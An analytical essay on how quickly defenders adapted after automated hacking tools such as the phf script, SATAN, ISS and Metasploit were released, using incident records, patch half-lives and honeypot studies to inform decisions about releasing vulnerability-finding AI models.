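# How long defenders have taken to adapt to automated hacking tools, and what that implies for releasing AI models

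## What does it mean for defenders to have adapted to a hacking tool?

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program, or in how it has been configured, that lets someone do things on a computer that its owner never meant to allow. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. A patch is a change to the software that removes a vulnerability, and it protects only the machines where it has been installed.

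Since the 1990s, programmers have built tools that find or exploit vulnerabilities automatically, and they have often released them to the public, so attackers and defenders could get them on the same day. Defenders then had to work to become as safe as they were before the release. Companies whose AI models can find vulnerabilities now have to judge how long such work takes, and the history of the older tools is the closest thing to a record of it. Measuring how long defenders took requires deciding when that work counts as done.

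### The life of one flaw

In the mid-1990s two web servers, Apache and NCSA HTTPd, came with a program called phf, which let visitors look up names and telephone numbers in a directory. The program failed to screen out one character from what visitors typed, so an outsider could run commands on the server, usually with the highest privileges. Jennifer Myers found the flaw and posted the details on 5 February 1996 to Bugtraq, a public mailing list about vulnerabilities. Over the next few weeks IBM and two emergency response teams, one of them the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, published advisories that explained how to fix it. In June somebody released a script that automated the attack, but only to fetch the server's password file. Few break-ins had been reported until then, but reports climbed steeply in August and continued until November 1998.

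Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh (2000), in *Windows of Vulnerability*, used reports to CERT/CC to piece together this history and those of flaws in a mail server and in the software that translates internet names into addresses. From these histories they derived a life cycle for vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is born when someone deploys the faulty software. The next stages are discovery, disclosure to a wider audience, correction, publicity and scripting, their term for any simplification that lets people with little skill carry out the attack. A vulnerability dies when the number of machines it can compromise becomes insignificant. In practice, this happens as much because owners retire old machines and attackers lose interest as because of patching.

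In all three cases a patch was available at least a month before organisations reported break-ins, and Arbaugh and colleagues concluded that automation, more than disclosure, sets off large-scale attacks. The evidence for this is suggestive but narrow. They chose the three vulnerabilities with the most incidents in CERT/CC's files, so they would have missed a flaw that somebody scripted but hardly anyone then attacked. Reporting was also voluntary, so the files may not include every break-in.

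The stages do not always come in the order they did for phf. CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD* (coordinated vulnerability disclosure) lists six events: the vendor learns of the flaw, the vendor has a fix ready, users deploy the fix, the public learns of the flaw, an exploit becomes public, and attacks begin. Six events can occur in 720 orders, but only 120 are possible here, because the vendor must know of the flaw before fixing it and users cannot deploy a fix before it is ready. Two simplifying assumptions reduce the number to 70: the vendor learns of the flaw either before the public or immediately after, and a public exploit itself informs the public of the flaw. CERT/CC's *On the Desirability of Possible Histories* counts histories in which attacks begin before the vendor knows of the flaw among the bad ones, and those in which users deploy the fix before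 any attack among the good. A vulnerability that attackers exploit before a patch exists is called a zero-day.

Whether a vendor works on a patch before or after a flaw becomes public depends largely on whom the discoverer tells first. Myers told everyone at once, which is called full disclosure. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) describes coordinated disclosure as today's de facto practice. The discoverer goes to an intermediary who helps deal with the vendor, and the vendor usually gets a fixed period to produce a patch before the details are published. Under full disclosure, the vendor may have to do this work after publication, when attackers also have the details.

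Automated tools enter this life cycle at different points. A fuzzer automates discovery by feeding a program large numbers of malformed inputs to find those that make it fail. An exploit framework, such as Metasploit, first released in 2003, packages many exploits behind one interface, so users don't have to write their own. The June 1996 script did roughly the same for phf alone. A vulnerability scanner checks many machines for known weaknesses, which helps attackers find targets and administrators find machines that still lack a patch. Attackers were already searching in bulk in the 1990s. In the mail-server case that Arbaugh and colleagues studied, some scans covered a network of several million machines.

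### Three kinds of adaptation

Uptake time is the time from a tool's release until attackers use it routinely. Adaptation time is the time from the release until defenders have closed the gap that the tool opened. Time-to-exploit applies to a single flaw and is the number of days from its patch or public disclosure to the first known attack. It is negative if the attack came first.

Uptake of the phf script took about two months, from its release in June 1996 to the jump in break-ins in August. How long defenders took to adapt depends on what adapting means. If it means having a correction available, they had adapted by February or March, before the script came out. If it means that the break-ins stopped, they took about 29 months from the script's release, or 33 from Myers's posting. These answers differ because some administrators had not applied the available correction to their servers.

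Installing a patch is only one way to adapt, and it protects only against the flaw it fixes. In March 1997 a researcher disclosed that an overlong username could cause a buffer overflow in the mail server, and he supplied a fix. In a buffer overflow, a program takes in more data than it has reserved room for, and the computer may then execute the excess as instructions. In July 1998 the university that maintained the server announced another problem, which turned out to be a buffer overflow in a different part of the login. An administrator who had installed the 1997 fix was again vulnerable to the same technique.

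A change to the product can stop the technique itself. An operating system that blocks code from running in memory reserved for data stops the simplest overflow attacks in every program it runs, including programs whose overflows nobody has found yet. The maker has to turn this protection on by default for it to protect ordinary users, since few people change default settings. The time taken to adapt might be measured from when someone first publishes the technique, or from when a tool makes it easy. The end point might be when the maker announces the change, when the maker ships it turned on, or when most machines in use run the new version. These dates can be years apart.

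The remaining kind of adaptation is a practice, such as regularly scanning one's own network, that organisations make routine or that a law or contract makes compulsory. This kind has the least definite end date, because the standard changes. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, says that monthly or quarterly scans were once an acceptable way to keep a software inventory up to date, but advises organisations to update it continuously instead. A company that still scans quarterly has adapted by the older standard but not by the newer one.

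Even for a single patch, it can be hard to tell when defenders have finished adapting. Souppaya and Scarfone note that an organisation can also respond to a vulnerability by disabling the affected feature, isolating the machine behind a firewall or removing the software. A count of missing patches therefore includes some machines that are already protected, and it can miss some that are still vulnerable, because some patches take effect only after a restart.

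*Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) shows how much the measured interval between exploitation and patch can depend on what is recorded as an attack. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, who work at Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, used public records and found both dates for 590 vulnerabilities. In their first run, one data feed had recorded the publication of exploit code as an attack, and such entries made up 40% of all the attack dates. Correcting this cut the number of vulnerabilities that seemed to have been attacked before disclosure from 458 to 86. Where evidence of a patch came after evidence of an attack, the median delay fell from 39.5 days to 10.6, although the attacks and patches themselves had not changed. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy now give every interval exactly one start and one end, and do not substitute another kind of date when the right one is missing.

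### The half-life

CERT/CC's list treats the deployment of a fix as a single event. In reality administrators fix machines one at a time over months, so a measure of patching has to describe a shrinking population. The usual one is the half-life, borrowed from radioactive decay: the time it takes until half of the affected machines have the fix. In the simplest model, administrators fix the same fraction of the remaining machines every day. The share still exposed after t days is then

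S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the half-life in days. Take an invented half-life of 30 days, which corresponds to fixing about 2.3% of the remaining machines each day. Half of the machines are still exposed after 30 days, a quarter after 60, and 12.5% after 90. If a million machines had the flaw, 125,000 of them are open to attack three months after the patch came out. The formula also works backwards. The time until only a share s remains is h × log₂(1/s), so getting down to 1% takes about 6.6 half-lives, or 199 days in this example.

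Real curves fall faster than this at first and much more slowly later. The Cyentia Institute, a security research firm, followed nearly 300 organisations for *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 3* and found that they closed a quarter of their vulnerabilities within 26 days of discovering them, half within 100 and three quarters within 392. With a half-life of 100 days, the formula gives 42 days for a quarter and 200 for three quarters.

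One reason is that some machines are patched faster than others. Suppose that half of a company's computers update themselves, with a half-life of 10 days, and that technicians patch the other half by hand, with a half-life of 90 days. Each group follows the formula exactly. Half of all the computers are patched after 25 days, and a single curve with that half-life would leave 8% exposed after 90 days. Instead, 25% are still exposed, nearly all of them in the group patched by hand. The computers that update themselves are mostly patched early, so the average patching rate among those still exposed keeps falling.

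Souppaya and Scarfone list many reasons why some machines are patched late. An organisation may have to wait for a scheduled outage or test the patch first, which is reasonable because a bad patch can halt operations just as an attack can. In heavily regulated sectors, the manufacturer may insist on certifying an update before customers install it. Some software is no longer supported by its vendor and will never get a patch, so the share of machines still vulnerable levels off above zero. A patched machine can also become vulnerable again when someone restores an old version from a backup or resets the device to vulnerable factory settings.

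The machines that stay unpatched longest matter more to an attacker than their number suggests, because a scanner lets the attacker go straight to them. A half-life describes only how long the typical machine takes to be patched.

### Base rates, reference classes and unfinished cases

A base rate is how often something happened in similar past cases. Forecasters start from it before they consider what is special about the case in front of them. The cases they count are called the reference class, and there is usually more than one way to choose them. According to Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*, organisations fixed half of their vulnerabilities in Google and Microsoft products in about 22 days, but took more than 900 days to fix half of those in Linux and SAP software. An estimate of how long patching takes therefore depends on which products the forecaster counts.

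The figure also depends on which organisations are studied. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 2* (2019) gave a median of 90 days for 12 firms, compared with the 100 days for nearly 300, and Empirical Security's *Remediation Half‑Life* gives 159 days for more than 500. All three analyses used data from customers of one company, Kenna Security, who were paying for help with this problem and may well have been quicker than other organisations.

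Choosing a reference class is harder for hacking tools, because there are few of them and the famous ones are known partly for the trouble they caused. A class of only famous tools will make the next tool look more dangerous than a class that also includes forgotten ones. An AI model that both finds flaws and writes exploits could be grouped with fuzzers or with exploit frameworks, and the histories of those two kinds of tools may differ.

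Some past cases have no end date yet. Statisticians call such cases censored, meaning that only the minimum length of the interval is known. The Cyentia Institute illustrates the effect with a sample of 1,000 vulnerability records, 750 closed and 250 still open. The closed ones took a mean of 70 days and a median of 20 to close. Many firms report a figure like this, which leaves out the cases that took longest. Treating the open ones as if they had closed on the last day of observation raises the mean to 108 days and the median to 24, but both are still too low because those vulnerabilities had not closed.

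The standard remedy, the Kaplan–Meier method, uses each record for as long as it was under observation. On the day of discovery, 10 of the 1,000 vulnerabilities closed, leaving 99% open. The next day 27 of the remaining 990 closed, so the estimated share still open fell to 0.99 × (1 − 27/990), or 96.3%. Another 23 were still open that day but nobody checked them again. They count among that day's 990 and then leave the calculation without being treated as closed, so the third day starts with 940. Repeating this for each day produces a curve that shows about 36% still open after three months. The half-life is the time at which the curve crosses 50%. The mean can't be calculated from the curve, because the longest-running vulnerability in the sample was still open when the data ended.

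If defenders still have not closed a gap twenty years after a tool's release, it should therefore be recorded as "at least twenty years". Leaving it out would make defenders look faster than they were, and recording it as exactly twenty years would also do so, but to a lesser degree.

Measuring adaptation also requires checking whether vulnerabilities that appear unpatched really are. Of the 3,758 exploited vulnerabilities that Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined, 3,168 had no dated evidence of a patch. But for about a quarter of those, the public record contained an undated link labelled as a patch. Many of these vulnerabilities probably had a fix all along, so counting them all as unpatched would exaggerate how long defenders took.

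## What happened after vulnerability scanners became public?

On 5 April 1995, Dan Farmer, an American security specialist, and Wietse Venema, a programmer at Eindhoven University of Technology, released SATAN (Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks), a vulnerability scanner that anyone could download for free from the internet. Security officials had warned in the weeks before the release that it would set off a wave of break-ins, so their predictions can be compared with what followed.

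### What SATAN checked

A user opened SATAN in a web browser, entered the name of a machine or a whole network, and chose a light, normal or heavy scan. The program contacted each machine's network services and used their replies to list known weaknesses the machine might have. According to *What SATAN Is* (1995), a description posted to Usenet a month before the release, the program reported problems without exploiting them and included a tutorial on how to fix each one. Its programmers also had more intrusive tools and believed intruders did too, but they chose not to release theirs.

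*Why Your Network is Still Vulnerable* (Martin, 1999) listed only ten weaknesses. Three concerned NFS, a system for sharing files between machines, which could expose a company's files to any computer that requested them. Others included password files that outsiders could fetch, a remote log-in service set to trust the entire internet, and old versions of the mail server Sendmail.

CERT/CC examined a test version of SATAN and published an advisory, *Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks (SATAN)* (1995), two days before the tool's release. The advisory matched most of the weaknesses to earlier warnings, some from 1991. CERT/CC judged that the flaws were not new, but that making them easy to find raised the threat to sites that had done nothing about them.

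Patches alone would not have closed the gap. *A Look at SATAN* (Fisher, 1995), written for CIAC, the US Department of Energy's incident response team, gave advice on each weakness. Administrators could fix the Sendmail flaws by installing the latest version. The log-in problem often came from manufacturers, who shipped many systems set by default to let everyone in. NFS had a weak method of identifying users, and Fisher's best suggestion was to find another implementation. Some vendors did not yet offer adequate access controls for the service that gave away password files. A diligent administrator might therefore have had to put a firewall in front of a service or switch it off.

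Scanners existed before SATAN was released in April 1995. Farmer's earlier program, COPS, examined only the machine it ran on. Christopher Klaus's Internet Security Scanner (ISS) could examine other people's machines over a network, and CERT/CC issued an advisory about it in 1993. Fisher considered the free version of ISS much less powerful than SATAN, partly because it had no user interface and tried fewer attacks. Still, attackers could already use ISS to scan for weaknesses, which makes it harder to say what SATAN added.

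### The argument over the release

In the Los Angeles Times' *Computer World Expects Devil of a Time With Satan Program* (1995), Farmer argued that the holes existed whether or not he published a program to find them, and that administrators left them open out of ignorance or laziness. He thought a free scanner that nobody could withdraw would force them to act, and that "system administrators will be racing to fix their systems". He expected many machines to be attacked in the meantime and considered the damage regrettable but worth it.

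Mike Higgins, who chaired the steering committee of FIRST, an association of 43 incident response teams, compared the release to giving a gun to a 12-year-old. He and others asked Farmer to restrict the program to a few people who would use it responsibly. Farmer refused. By then, someone whom investigators identified as the fugitive hacker Kevin Mitnick had already stolen an early copy in February.

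Farmer's best-known opponent was Donn Parker, a veteran security expert. Pessimists Archive's *Before MYTHOS, SATAN* (2026), a history of the episode, quotes Parker's forecast that the internet was about to be "completely wrecked in a sea of information anarchy". Parker wanted controlled distribution and likened releasing SATAN freely to handing out rocket launchers at libraries and schools. Farmer replied that controlled distribution of information does not work.

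Much of this disagreement depends on who would gain a new ability from SATAN. If most intruders already had similar tools, restricting its release would mainly keep it from administrators. If most did not, releasing it freely would create new attackers at once, while administrators would need time to repair their machines. Skilled intruders had little use for SATAN, but its simple interface might help people who could not have written a scanner themselves.

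In *SATAN ATTACKS EVERYWHERE* (Klaus, 1995), a message to the Bugtraq mailing list, Klaus explained that he had first released ISS for free and then turned it into a commercial product, partly to prevent abuse and lawsuits. He wrote that the commercial version would scan only particular networks and that he had not heard of any intruders using it. This is weak evidence that the restriction worked, because he was selling that version and intruders had no reason to tell him if they used it.

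SATAN's release was partly controlled. Response teams received test versions, and CERT/CC told administrators the exact hour of the release, what to repair beforehand, and where to get COPS and ISS to check their own machines. Readers of the Los Angeles Times on 1 March had five weeks to prepare, but the detailed advisory came only two days before the release.

### The first months

Klaus wrote his message four days after the release and opened it by joking that the internet had survived. He expected a few sites to be attacked with SATAN but thought the press had greatly exaggerated the danger. The program needed extra software and more memory than many personal computers had, and he thought most would-be intruders could run only the simplest scripts.

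Defenders responded quickly in some ways. Within two days of SATAN's release, CIAC was offering Courtney, a program that watched for SATAN's pattern of connections and reported where they came from. SATAN itself had a flaw that could disclose a password, and a corrected version was available by 21 April, when CERT's revised advisory, *SATAN Vulnerability* (1995), appeared. Advice for particular systems took longer. CIAC published *Protecting IBM AIX Systems Against SATAN* (1995) on 8 May, more than a month after the release. Around the same time, according to Pessimists Archive, Parker conceded that his predictions had not come true, though he thought they eventually would.

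CERT/CC then began to publish regular summaries of the attacks that sites reported to it. Its July 1995 summary, 16 weeks after SATAN's release, described a large increase in attacks and probes against NFS. Many succeeded, usually giving the intruder full control of the machine, and programs that automated them had become widespread. Three of SATAN's ten checks were for NFS. But the summary did not mention SATAN, and the programs it described carried out attacks, while SATAN only reported weaknesses.

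The evidence about ISS is clearer. In its September 1995 summary, CERT/CC reported that intruders were using ISS to scan large ranges of addresses, and that it knew of many systems they had then taken full control of. By its November summary, it was receiving several reports of such scans each week. This was about two years after CERT/CC's first advisory on ISS. Intruders may have used the tool routinely before CERT/CC mentioned it, so two years is a rough upper limit on how long they took to adopt it. Their use of ISS also shows that a scanner intended for administrators could lead to serious break-ins, even though the scanner that had alarmed the press does not appear in these reports.

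On 18 December 1995, CERT/CC described a broader campaign in *Widespread Attacks on Internet Sites*, and its January 1996 summary said the same activity was continuing. Intruders used automated tools to find weaknesses in NFS and in the password service that SATAN also checked, then exploited other flaws to take over the machines. CERT/CC had issued an advisory about one of those flaws in 1993 and about another less than three weeks before the December warning, though some of the attacks may have started before the second advisory. The attackers could therefore exploit recently discovered flaws as well as ones that administrators had left unfixed for two years.

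### Farmer's survey, twenty months later

Farmer had predicted that administrators would race to repair their machines. In November and December 1996 he checked about 2,200 computers using SATAN and some extra tests, and published the results in *Shall We Dust Moscow?* (Farmer, 1996). He selected 1,734 machines that hosted prominent websites of banks, credit unions, newspapers, US federal bodies and businesses selling sex. He drew another 469 at random from a published list of internet hosts for comparison.

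Farmer classed a problem as red if an intruder could break in with a few simple commands or a widely available program. A yellow problem was either less serious in itself or a sign of a possible red one that he could confirm only with more intrusive testing. He reports in *Conclusions and Recommendations* that 31.1% of the selected machines had a red problem and another 33.9% had only a yellow one, so about 65% were vulnerable in some way. In the random group, 17.3% had a red problem and 15.8% only a yellow one, or 33% in all. Banks did worse than average, with 36% having a red problem, although an intruder could not have stolen money through their websites, which were mostly advertisements.

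Farmer called these figures upper limits. Venema, who had reviewed the data, told Garfinkel (1996, *SATAN uncovers high risk of Web attack*) that they were probably conservative. The two statements concern different quantities. Some machines on which Farmer suspected one of the flaws may not have had it, so the share with these flaws could be lower. The share that a determined intruder could break into could be higher, because SATAN recognised only widely known weaknesses. Farmer estimated that share at about three quarters of the selected sites.

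The survey is not enough to calculate a half-life, because nobody had examined a comparable sample before April 1995 and Farmer's extra tests covered flaws that SATAN had not originally checked. The internet was also growing fast, so new machines could have kept the vulnerable share high even if existing owners had adapted. For example, if owners had repaired every machine that was online at SATAN's release, but the number of machines then doubled and 60% of the new ones arrived vulnerable, the overall share would be 30%, close to what Farmer found in the random group. Richard Pethia, who managed CERT/CC, told a US Senate subcommittee in 1996 that intruders watched for newly connected machines because their owners had often not finished configuring them. Only safer defaults would have protected such machines from the moment they went online.

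The difference between the two groups is also hard to interpret. All the selected machines ran web servers, and Farmer thought the main problem was that owners used a single machine for too many jobs. That would make prominent sites more vulnerable even if their administrators were as careful as those at other sites.

Still, the results suggest there was no general rush to repair machines. Very few administrators visibly responded to the survey, even though the release of the program used to scan them had made national news twenty months earlier. Scanning left traces in the machines' logs, and Courtney or a similar program would have raised an alarm. Yet in *Testing methodology* Farmer reports that only three people e-mailed him about the survey, and that six other sites sent a brief query to his computer. More administrators may have noticed and done nothing, or complained to someone else.

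### How scanning became a duty

When SATAN came out, CERT/CC had already recommended that administrators scan their own systems, and commercial scanners existed. Defenders therefore had tools and advice without any delay, but organisations were not required to scan until much later.

In 1996 Farmer argued that most organisations lacked the staff to monitor their own systems. He proposed that outside specialists scan companies' systems regularly and that a trusted organisation certify sites that met a clear security standard. He also wanted vendors to ship safer products, which he thought was the only real long-term solution and the hardest to achieve.

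SATAN soon fell behind commercial scanners. By 1999, Martin wrote, these checked for more than 500 weaknesses, but books and magazines were still recommending SATAN, which checked for ten. He complained that people audited their networks with such tools and suffered a break-in days later. An organisation could thus have scanned its network and still got little protection, because a scanner needs new checks as people discover new flaws. Martin preferred SAINT, a scanner that other programmers had built on SATAN and were still updating.

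Another free scanner, Nessus, had appeared in 1998, three years after SATAN. Its creator, Renaud Deraison, made each check a separate module, so users could add new ones without rewriting the program. This made it easier for a free tool to keep up with new vulnerabilities, though Nessus's release date does not show how many organisations used it.

The payment-card industry made vulnerability scanning compulsory in December 2004, when the major card companies published a common security standard, PCI DSS, for businesses that handle card data. It required them to scan their networks at least every three months and after significant changes, and to have a qualified outside company do the scans from the internet. This was nine years and eight months after SATAN's release, and eight years after Farmer had proposed regular outside scans. The nine years and eight months may be quite different from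 the time it took for most machines to become safer, because many organisations must have started scanning earlier, others did not handle cards, and some that were covered by the rule may not have complied.

### Scanning the whole internet

While planning his survey, Farmer considered trying internet addresses at random. He estimated that only about one in a thousand was in use and that finding one active machine would take about 42 minutes, so he worked from a list instead. An intruder with many computers could have worked faster, but searching the entire internet for a particular weakness was still a large undertaking.

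In August 1999, four years and four months after SATAN's release, Elias Levy, who ran Bugtraq, announced that a group had scanned more than 36 million machines, most of the internet at the time. He wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had publicly done this before (Levy 1999, *Internet Auditing Project*). The group published its scanner's source code along with the results, so others could use the method.

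Later tools reduced the effort further. Shodan, which John Matherly launched in 2009, regularly scans the internet and lets users search the stored results, so someone looking for a certain kind of device doesn't have to run a scan. ZMap and Masscan followed in 2013, 18 years after SATAN. ZMap's developers at the University of Michigan reported that one ordinary computer with a fast connection could try every standard 32-bit internet address in under 45 minutes. A researcher or an intruder could now search all those addresses in roughly the time Farmer had expected to spend finding one machine.

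Such a search finds machines that answer on a particular channel, whether or not they are vulnerable, and many users of these tools are researchers or defenders. But once somebody publishes a flaw, an attacker who can recognise the affected software no longer needs weeks to find the machines that run it. An obscure machine with an old flaw may have gone unnoticed in 1995 because nobody happened to look there, but after 2013 its owner could not count on that.

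### Were the fears about SATAN empty?

Pessimists Archive likens the panic over SATAN to the alarm over Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic AI model that finds vulnerabilities. The post's sponsor, the free-speech organisation FIRE, campaigns against restrictions on publishing code, but the post's central fact, that the internet was not wrecked, is not in doubt. It is much less clear from the records of the time whether SATAN did little harm.

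*Security Incidents on the Internet* (Howard, 1998) is the most detailed study of internet security incidents from this period. It analysed 4,299 incidents that sites had reported to CERT/CC from 1989 to 1995. Howard defined an incident as a group of attacks linked by their source, method and timing. The number of incidents had grown by at least 41% in every earlier year but fell slightly between 1994 and 1995, the year the vulnerability scanner SATAN came out. Relative to the number of machines online, break-ins declined over the period as a whole. Howard estimated that a typical machine would be involved in an incident at most about once in 45 years.

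Pethia, however, told the Senate that annual reports to CERT/CC had risen to more than 2,400 by 1995, over half the total Howard counted across seven years. They must have counted incidents differently, and whether a small change appears as a rise or a fall may depend on the method. Howard also found that only 18% of incident records mentioned any tool, and 2.6% mentioned scanners. Nobody had recorded tools systematically, so the record of an attack that began with SATAN could easily omit it.

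Most attacks never reached the files. In one US military study, victims reported about 1 attack in 140, and in another about 1 in 8. Howard's estimates of total attacks in 1995 therefore ranged from 40,000 to 2.5 million. If SATAN had caused several thousand additional attacks, these figures would not show it.

Incident reports are more reliable for detecting a catastrophe than a small incident. If victims report each attack independently with probability p, the chance that an incident of n attacks goes unreported is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1 in 140, that chance is 93% for an incident of ten attacks but less than 0.1% for one of a thousand. Howard used similar reasoning to argue that CERT/CC was unlikely to have missed more than 4% of severe incidents. Reports are probably not independent, since an administrator who overlooks one attack may overlook the next. Even so, an internet-wide disaster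 of the sort Parker predicted would have involved so many sites that some of them would surely have reported it.

The warnings may also have helped keep the toll low. Administrators who read CERT/CC's advisory could close the holes before an intruder found them. Farmer's survey can't show how many did, because it has no earlier sample to compare with, but it does show that many machines remained open. Attackers evidently had not run out of easy targets, perhaps because there was still little to gain from breaking in. The internet had about 3 million machines when SATAN came out, and Farmer wrote at the end of 1996 that intruders had mostly been benign so far but might not stay that way once money started to move over public networks.

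SATAN's narrow purpose also limits the comparison with later tools. It reported known weaknesses but did not exploit them, and administrators could remove or block most of those weaknesses the day it was released. When a program finds a flaw that nobody knew about, even a careful administrator has no patch to install until the vendor writes one.

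## How fast did attackers take up published exploits?

After a scan with SATAN, the user still had to know how to break in. An exploit framework provides the code to do that, and anyone can use a new exploit from the day it comes out. The sooner attackers use it, the less time defenders have to protect themselves.

### What Metasploit did for its users

HD Moore's Metasploit is the best-known exploit framework, and it is free. Version 1.0 came out on 6 October 2003 with 11 exploits. According to *Metasploit Hits 1000 Exploits* (2012), by the security company Rapid7, the total reached 18 in April 2004, 177 in March 2007, 716 in August 2011 and 1,000 on 7 December 2012. Contributors added about one exploit a week between 2004 and 2007, and about four a week by 2012. Rapid7 had by then taken over the project and was paying people to work on it full time, but outsiders still wrote more than half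 of the exploits.

Before such tools existed, someone who wanted to use a newly disclosed flaw had to write an exploit or find a person willing to share one. *Metasploit*, a 2008 column in Linux Magazine, describes an argument between the columnist and a friend about how hard it would be to exploit a flaw in the system that translates internet names into addresses. The friend told the columnist to write the exploit. The columnist saw no point, because somebody would publish one within days or weeks, probably as a ready-made Metasploit module, and this is what happened. Two commercial frameworks, Core Impact and Canvas, already offered ready-made exploits to paying customers, so Metasploit mainly gave more people access to them.

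Many Metasploit modules may never have been used in an attack. VulnCheck (2024), a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, found evidence of real attacks on the flaws behind 26% of the modules. The share was 56% for flaws from 2020 onwards and 19% for older ones, a difference VulnCheck thought came largely from poor records of earlier attacks. Of the 665 modules whose flaws had evidence of attacks, 443 came out on or before the date of that evidence. For the other 222, attackers had an exploit before Metasploit's users did. The share of modules released before attacks began is probably lower than these figures suggest, because the evidence often dates from well after the first attacks.

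### Attacks within a day of release

*Empirical Study of the Impact of Metasploit-Related Attacks* (Ramirez-Silva and Dacier, 2007) provides the most direct evidence on how quickly attackers used new Metasploit modules. Ramirez-Silva and Dacier wanted to know how much of the internet's attack traffic came from "script kiddies", people with little skill who run other people's tools. They chose Metasploit because security specialists regarded it as the typical script-kiddie tool.

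Their data came from Leurré.com, a network of honeypots, which are machines with no legitimate users that exist only to record attacks. The network had nearly four years of recordings from about 50 platforms in 30 countries. Each platform imitated three computers. The project sorted attacking addresses into about 150,000 clusters. Addresses in the same cluster had behaved almost identically towards a platform, so they were probably running the same tool.

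To find out which clusters came from Metasploit, Ramirez-Silva and Dacier ran the exploits in version 2.7 against one of these platforms in a laboratory and made about 4,000 recordings. They then looked for clusters that had contacted the same services as in a recording, in the same order, on the same number of machines and with similar numbers of packets. About 19,000 clusters matched, which was far too many. A single exploit matched 3,287 of them, most likely because other tools contacted the same service in a similar way.

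They therefore used timing to separate Metasploit from the rest. They kept a cluster only if its busiest day in the four years fell within five days of the matching module's first appearance, and if it was either new at that point or unusually active compared with the surrounding two months. This left about 700 clusters.

Attacks from these clusters were concentrated between one day before a module's release and two days after it. They peaked the day after release, and dropped almost immediately after the two days. They came from 72 countries and reached honeypots all over the world. Some started before the official release, so a few people evidently had the exploit early, or had a different one that left the same traces.

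Ramirez-Silva and Dacier also tried looser filters. One used the release dates of later Metasploit versions, in case publicity for a new version revived interest in old modules. It added about 1,300 clusters with a similar pattern, although single exploits caused its two highest days. On one of those days, nearly 230 machines attacked, but only honeypots in Luxembourg and France recorded them. Another filter accepted clusters that had first appeared within two days of a release, even if their busiest day came much later. It added 80 clusters, whose activity also jumped just after release.

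They had expected unskilled script kiddies to produce a different pattern, with attacks building up over several days as news of an exploit spread by word of mouth, then fading over days or weeks. They concluded that the users were organised people who watched for new modules and immediately tried them against the whole internet, probably from machines they had already taken over.

The main filter could have produced part of this pattern. If a module's use had built up over three weeks, the busiest day of its cluster would have fallen outside the window, and Ramirez-Silva and Dacier would have discarded the cluster. The steep fall after the first few days is therefore weak evidence that there were no slower users. The concentration within the window is more convincing, because little in the filter favoured the day after release over the fourth day after. The number of clusters also seems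 too large for chance. If the busiest days had fallen at random over four years, an 11-day window would have included about 0.75% of the 19,000 clusters, or around 140.

The honeypots also imitated real services only superficially, and with 150 addresses they would mostly have recorded attackers who scanned large parts of the internet. Someone who tried a module on a few chosen computers would almost certainly have missed them all, so the data can't rule out that script kiddies used Metasploit. But they make it likely that by 2007 some attackers were using new modules worldwide within about a day, which left administrators who waited for a monthly maintenance day no time to patch before attacks began.

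### Does publishing exploit code lead to more attacks?

Publishing an exploit that attackers take up this quickly could increase the total harm, or it could just bring forward attacks that would have happened anyway. The seventh volume of Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction* addresses this question with much larger data sets, covering almost 60,000 vulnerabilities published from 2017 to 2020. Its patching data came from nearly 500 organisations, and much of its attack data came from security devices made by Fortinet.

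Exploit code was public for 6.5% of the vulnerabilities, sensors had recorded attacks on 3.7%, and both were true of 1.3%. Attackers had thus attacked about 20% of the vulnerabilities with public code, compared with 2.6% of the others. But about two thirds of the vulnerabilities they attacked had no public exploit code, so they were able to get exploits elsewhere.

Among the attacked flaws, those with public exploit code had nearly 15 times as much recorded attack activity as the rest, across six times as many organisations. Relative to the patch date, attacks came on average 98 days earlier when the code was released before the patch than when the patch came first. The previous volume put this difference at 47 days. Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute warn against reading much into the exact number, because the gap between the two groups keeps widening and a longer observation period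 gives a larger average.

Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute found no sign that publishing exploits early pushes administrators to act, as some researchers argue it does. Organisations took an average of 63 days to fix flaws whose exploit code had come out before the patch, and 53 days when the patch had come first. The half-lives were 112 and 97 days respectively. The signatures that security devices use to recognise attacks also tended to appear later when the exploit came first. Kenna and Cyentia concluded that publishing exploits before patches helps attackers more than defenders, and suggested that the same might be true of publishing them at all.

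Kenna, which commissioned the analysis, sells software that helps companies decide which vulnerabilities to fix first, partly by tracking exploit code, so it benefits if customers believe that exploit code matters. A more serious problem is that the two groups of vulnerabilities probably differ in other ways. A flaw that gives full control of a widely used program attracts both attackers and researchers who publish exploits, so it would tend to have public code and many attacks even if the code had no effect on the attacks. Attacks can also lead to public code, when somebody publishes an exploit after seeing it in an attack. And public code makes it easier to write a detection signature, so sensors may recognise more of the attacks on those flaws.

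The 98-day figure has a further weakness, because the count starts on the day of the patch. Suppose that attackers first use a flaw 100 days after it becomes public, whatever the vendor does. If the patch arrives on day 10, the attack comes 90 days after the patch. If somebody publishes an exploit on day 30 and the patch arrives on day 60, the attack comes 40 days after the patch. The attack appears to come 50 days sooner, although it happens on the same day in both cases. Flaws whose exploits precede their patches are likely to include many with late patches, so some of the 98 days may reflect slower vendors rather than faster attackers.

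Academic studies of disclosure have found somewhat different results for the total number of attacks. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms to compare flaws that discoverers had announced publicly with flaws disclosed first to vendors or security companies. Attacks on the publicly announced flaws started sooner, spread faster and reached more firms, especially in periods when many other vulnerabilities came out, but the total number of attacks was about the same.

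In a summary for the LSE Business Review, Ransbotham and Mitra add that attacks under full disclosure ended sooner. They infer that defenders had put countermeasures in place earlier, since attackers give up when an exploit stops working. This conflicts with the slower patching and slower signatures in Kenna's data, but the two comparisons differ, because full disclosure doesn't always include an exploit and defenders can block an attack without patching. The inference is also indirect, as attackers may instead have moved on to a newer, more attractive flaw.

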